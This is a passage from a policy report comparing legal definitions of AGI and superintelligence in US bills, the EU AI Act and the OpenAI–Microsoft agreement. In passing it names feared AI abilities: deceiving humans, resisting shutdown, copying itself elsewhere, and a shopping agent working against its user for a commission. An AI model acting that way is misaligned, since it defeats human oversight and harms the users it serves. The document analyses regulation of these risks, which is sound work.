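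The order's definition is provisional. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in section 1. No proposal seems to have become public by the start of December, though one may exist, because the adviser only has to submit it to the president. The broad definition applies until Congress or the president replaces it. A narrower one would exclude the spam filter, but agencies would then need another name for ordinary AI, because the order directs them to stop using the old one.

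### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. The Standard reports that Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". When the sponsors introduced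 the bill, their new release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which links to the bill's text, describes the bill's standard as beating people in most domains or tasks.

| Account | Stage | Compared with people | Breadth |
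|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary | Announcement, 3 September | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors' first press release | Announcement, 3 September | Surpasses | Not specified |
| Sponsors' second press release | Introduction, 23 September | Exceeds | Most domains |
| Stan | Introduced bill | Beats | Most domains or tasks |
| The Standard | Introduced bill | Surpasses | Most fields |

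According to all the accounts of the introduced bill, a system has to do better than people. The phrase "match or exceed" therefore comes from the announcement, and an AGI that only equals people would not meet this part of the bill's definition.

The earlier wording would have merged AGI with superintelligence. The sponsors announced their bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI. If AGI means matching people across a broad range of tasks, the summary would ban it, and by Brockman's account that ban could cover GPT-6 Astra. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) makes the usual distinction, placing superintelligence above an AGI that could equal human reasoning.

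None of these accounts specifies which people the system has to beat, so dropping "match" makes less difference than it seems to. Suppose testers try a system on 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult on 80, the average professional in the relevant field on 45 and the best person alive on 5. The system exceeds human performance on most tasks only if the comparison is with the average adult, so the choice of people could decide the case. The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters only for tasks where the system and the people tie.

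The introduced definition is also much easier to meet than Bostrom's, since a system can outperform people by any margin and has to do so only in most domains. A system that was slightly better than professionals at 55 of 100 tasks and very bad at the rest would qualify, though most people would hesitate to call it an AGI, let alone a superintelligence.

#### The second definition, and the warning signs

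A system also counts as a superintelligence if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. In Stan's account, it must be able to both plan and carry this out. This criterion doesn't require broad ability, so a system that was superhuman only at attacking computer networks might meet it. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. But no laboratory can test directly whether a system could overthrow a government. Testers would have to infer this from simulations, and a court would have to decide whether a system in a sealed laboratory is "able" to do something it lacks the access to do.

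Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) defines superintelligence by a similar list of abilities, including speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The law firm seems to have merged the precursors with superintelligence itself, since the sponsors' release defines superintelligence by general performance or the power to disempower humanity.

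The warning signs may cover more systems than the ban on superintelligence does. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, so a rule against deception needs limits to exempt it. A rule against helping with biological weapons likewise needs limits to exempt ordinary medical software.

### The pause at 10²⁵ operations

The bill's temporary pause depends on how much computation was used to train a system, not on how well it performs. According to The Standard, it applies to AI trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that weren't already released. Counting integer operations is a sensible precaution, because developers could otherwise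 avoid the limit by changing how their computers store numbers.

For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and $D$ is the number of tokens of text it trains on. The factor of 6 covers the arithmetic needed to process each token and then adjust the model. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Doubling the parameters would raise this to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the pause would apply.

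A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, which is a great advantage over a definition based on abilities that nobody can measure until the system exists. But the number is an unreliable guide to what a system can do. If algorithms continue to become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The bill has the department's secretary adjust the limit annually, which could solve this problem if the secretary is willing to lower it.

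After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department and approval before each public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That fits the pause, which allows released systems to stay in use, but it would be less certain under the permanent ban if a court chose the average adult as its baseline.

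Both bills are still in committee, and their wording could change. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in November, but that it is unclear what their AI legislation will look like.

### Autonomy as part of the definition

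Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different definition a year earlier. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says their bill, S. 2938, would set up a programme of tests at the Department of Energy to measure how likely serious AI incidents are. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and training data.

CongressDocket summarises the bill's "artificial superintelligence" as AI that enables both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, among other things. The natural reading is that a system needs all of these features, including autonomy. By contrast, neither part of the Sanders–Casar definition mentions autonomy, although a system that could carry out a plan to overthrow a government would need a good deal of it. CongressDocket's summary may use "superhuman" loosely, as some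 accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill used "surpass".

A definition that requires autonomy can create a loophole. Suppose a company has a system that outdoes everyone at everything, and it adds a button that a person must press every hour. The button would take the system outside the definition only if autonomy means permission to run unattended, rather than the capacity to do so. OpenAI's charter has the same ambiguity. The word "enables" favours capacity, because an AI that could run for months enables long operation even if its owner doesn't allow it. But that word comes from a summary, and the company's lawyers would argue for the other reading.

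A developer couldn't avoid the bill's testing requirement by denying that its model was superintelligent, because the requirement would apply to any advanced AI system. CongressDocket reports that the bill defines such a system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold.

The meaning of "deploy" might matter more. The bill, as quoted by Congress.wiki, defines it as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by releasing an open-source model. A company that set 10,000 agents to work on its own research wouldn't be deploying them. This leaves a large gap for dangers that come from autonomy, because agents can act without supervision as easily inside a company as outside it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, covers this case. Crowell & Moring report that it would let the commerce secretary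 suspend a developer's internal use of a model as well as its deployment.

Autonomy can also be enough to meet a definition without being necessary. A June 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) lists several kinds of artificial intelligence, and a system needs to fit only one. The first kind includes an artificial system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", which arguably describes a thermostat. But Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the draft defines frontier models and catastrophic risk separately, so it doesn't have to impose the same duties on thermostats and frontier models.

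### Can a law ban something nobody has defined?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence ban*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, uses a similar description.

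Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, objected that the Statement left superintelligence undefined and that nobody could turn it into policy. The first complaint is partly unfair, because the introduction sets a high and fairly clear bar. The AI must significantly outperform every human at nearly all cognitive work, though the Statement gives no test for whether a system does. Supporters can reply that a public statement sets a goal and that legislators write definitions later, as Sanders and Casar tried to do.

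The second complaint is stronger because better wording wouldn't resolve it. Under a ban on development, a company has to know which training runs to cancel, but the Statement describes a finished system, and companies often can't predict in detail what a new model will be able to do. If testers discover a superintelligence after training, the ban has already failed, at least on its supporters' view of the danger. A workable ban therefore needs a substitute criterion that people can check in advance, such as the amount of computing power or a regulator's approval of the plan. The Sanders–Casar bill uses both, which answers much of Ball's objection, but people still dispute whether these criteria would stop the right projects.

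### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights once covered only what OpenAI built before it reached AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's rights by applying its own definition of AGI, which included phrases as vague as "most economically valuable work".

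The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could earn the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This financial test is easier to apply than the one in OpenAI's charter, but profit measures none of the four properties. A narrow system that designed very successful medicines might earn $100 billion, while a system as able as any person could earn nothing if governments forbade its sale.

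The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. If that share were 20 per cent and OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would save OpenAI $6 billion.

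Having a panel decide is better than leaving the decision to the company that profits from it. But a panel doesn't supply a definition, and the companies didn't announce one. Honest experts such as Chollet and Agüera y Arcas could examine the same system and disagree, so the choice of panellists might determine the result.

In September 2026, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. By then, whether OpenAI had reached AGI apparently no longer mattered financially, which helps explain why he could welcome people to "the AGI era" as a personal opinion. Under the original terms, a similar announcement from OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's rights to new models.

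### Three systems under each definition

The table applies these definitions to an ordinary spam filter, GPT-6 Astra and a hypothetical protein model. The protein model predicts protein shapes and designs new proteins better than any scientist, but it works only on request and can do nothing else. The classifications are this report's judgements.

| Definition | Spam filter | GPT-6 Astra | Superhuman protein model |
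|---|---|---|---|
| US order, "Super Intelligence" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sanders–Casar summary, "match or exceed" | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Sanders–Casar bill, "exceeds" | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Sanders–Casar bill, able to disempower humanity | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Sanders–Casar bill, warning signs | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
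| Sanders–Casar bill, pause at 10²⁵ operations | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless unusually large |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, superintelligence | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit test | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

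The order covers all three systems, while the Statement, which is also about "superintelligence", covers none of them. A law banning Super Intelligence as the order defines it would ban mail filters.

Whether Astra qualifies is unclear in most rows. The answer under "exceeds" depends on which people Astra is compared with and how many office tasks it can do reliably. The answer under the charter also depends on whether most valuable work includes plumbing. Better tests would help measure Astra's reliability on office tasks, but they wouldn't settle whether plumbing counts. The pause gives a definite answer because even GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and Astra almost certainly took more.

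A rule based on breadth of ability can miss a narrow system such as the protein model. A model that designed a dangerous protein on request could help a terrorist without being an AGI, a superintelligence or an agent. Only the bill's provision on warning signs might cover such a model, because that provision concerns a particular dangerous ability.

### Rules that avoid the words

Legislators can regulate these systems without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. The simplest way is to set a threshold for training compute. These thresholds become less reliable as algorithms improve, and they don't account for what people do with a model after training. A new harness, the software around a model, can greatly improve its results, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but a threshold based on training would treat the model the same with either harness.

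The European Union's AI Act bases some of its rules on how broad a model's abilities are. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't require human-level ability, so an average chatbot qualifies. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough indicator, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. A model trained only to work on proteins or play chess wouldn't qualify, however good it was or however much computing it used.

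The Act places further duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same number as in the Sanders–Casar bill, but the developer can argue that a particular model doesn't. This is a better use of a compute threshold than treating it as a definition, because evidence about the model's abilities can settle the question. The drawback is that developers who can afford expensive lawyers have more room to argue.

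Capability triggers apply when a system can do something specific. Crowell & Moring describe a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable models themselves) until safeguards are in place. Lau and colleagues cite a report that a revised FRONTIER Act would instead require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement work. A capability trigger can cover a narrow system that a ban on superintelligence would not.

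The test is hard to choose. An AI that writes most of a company's code already contributes to the next model. "Capable" could mean capable with human help, without it, or with ten times the budget. The law would also have to specify the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. If testers use a poor harness, a dangerous model may pass, and the developer could improve the harness the next day.

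Other rules limit what people permit a system to do. When police use AI to identify someone from a face or other biometric data, the EU's Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule applies however capable the system is, so nobody has to decide whether the software is intelligent. But in practice the system may still make the decision. If two officers must each check 1,000 matches in an eight-hour shift, they have less than 30 seconds for each and may simply approve every match.

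The AI Kill Switch Act, planned by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophes. That power preserves human control over an autonomous system without restricting its daily work. But an order given after a catastrophe has begun can't undo the damage, and a shutdown helps only if the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

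Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act deals with whose interests a system serves, a property the other rules leave out. Crowell & Moring report that it would give verified agents access to major online platforms while they act in the best interest of consumers. The proposal resembles the duty of loyalty that Aguirre wants for personal assistants. A shopping agent can act against its user's interests to earn a commission without any superhuman ability, so a rule that applied only once "personal superintelligence" existed would come too late.

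| Type of rule | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Resources used in training | Efficient models and better harnesses |
| EU's general-purpose model | Breadth | Dangerous narrow systems |
| Capability trigger | Particular abilities | Abilities that the test fails to reveal |
| Human approval | Permitted autonomy | People who approve without checking |
| Duty to the user | Whose interests the system serves | Users who want to do harm |

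### The case for broad wording, and its cost

Precise rules are easier to evade than vague ones. A company facing a limit of 10²⁵ training operations can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and spend the savings on a better harness. It could also train several specialised models below the limit and connect them. A ban on anything that "exceeds human performance" would still apply if the resulting system was good enough, however the company built it.

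American drug law had the same problem. Chemists got around bans on listed drugs by changing the molecules slightly, so in 1986 Congress extended the rules to substances "substantially similar" to the listed ones. This closed the loophole, but courts then had to decide how similar two molecules must be. Judges would find similarity to human cognitive performance much harder to assess, because chemists can at least compare the structures of molecules.

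The harm vagueness does also depends on how the law uses the term. CongressDocket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense* describes a proposal for an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. If its members understand AGI too broadly, they will waste some time in meetings. The Sanders–Casar bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations, and US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Even if the courts upheld it, a careful company might abandon a harmless medical system that could fall within the definition. A careless company might continue with its own system and hope that prosecutors would choose the average professional as the baseline.

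A law can combine broad and specific wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, and also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to track. A new poison is illegal even if it isn't listed, but inspectors can do most of their work from the lists. The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar structure, with a broad ban and a pause defined by numbers.

The bill's heaviest penalties would be fairer if they applied only to violations that a developer could recognise in advance. A prosecutor could use computing records to prove that a company had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations during the pause. Proving that a model exceeds people in most domains would take months of expert testimony about which people and which domains. For the part of the bill that covers such models, letting the regulator order the company to stop and submit to tests would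 be more suitable than a prison sentence. The company would then know what the regulator considered illegal before anyone faced a criminal charge for continuing.
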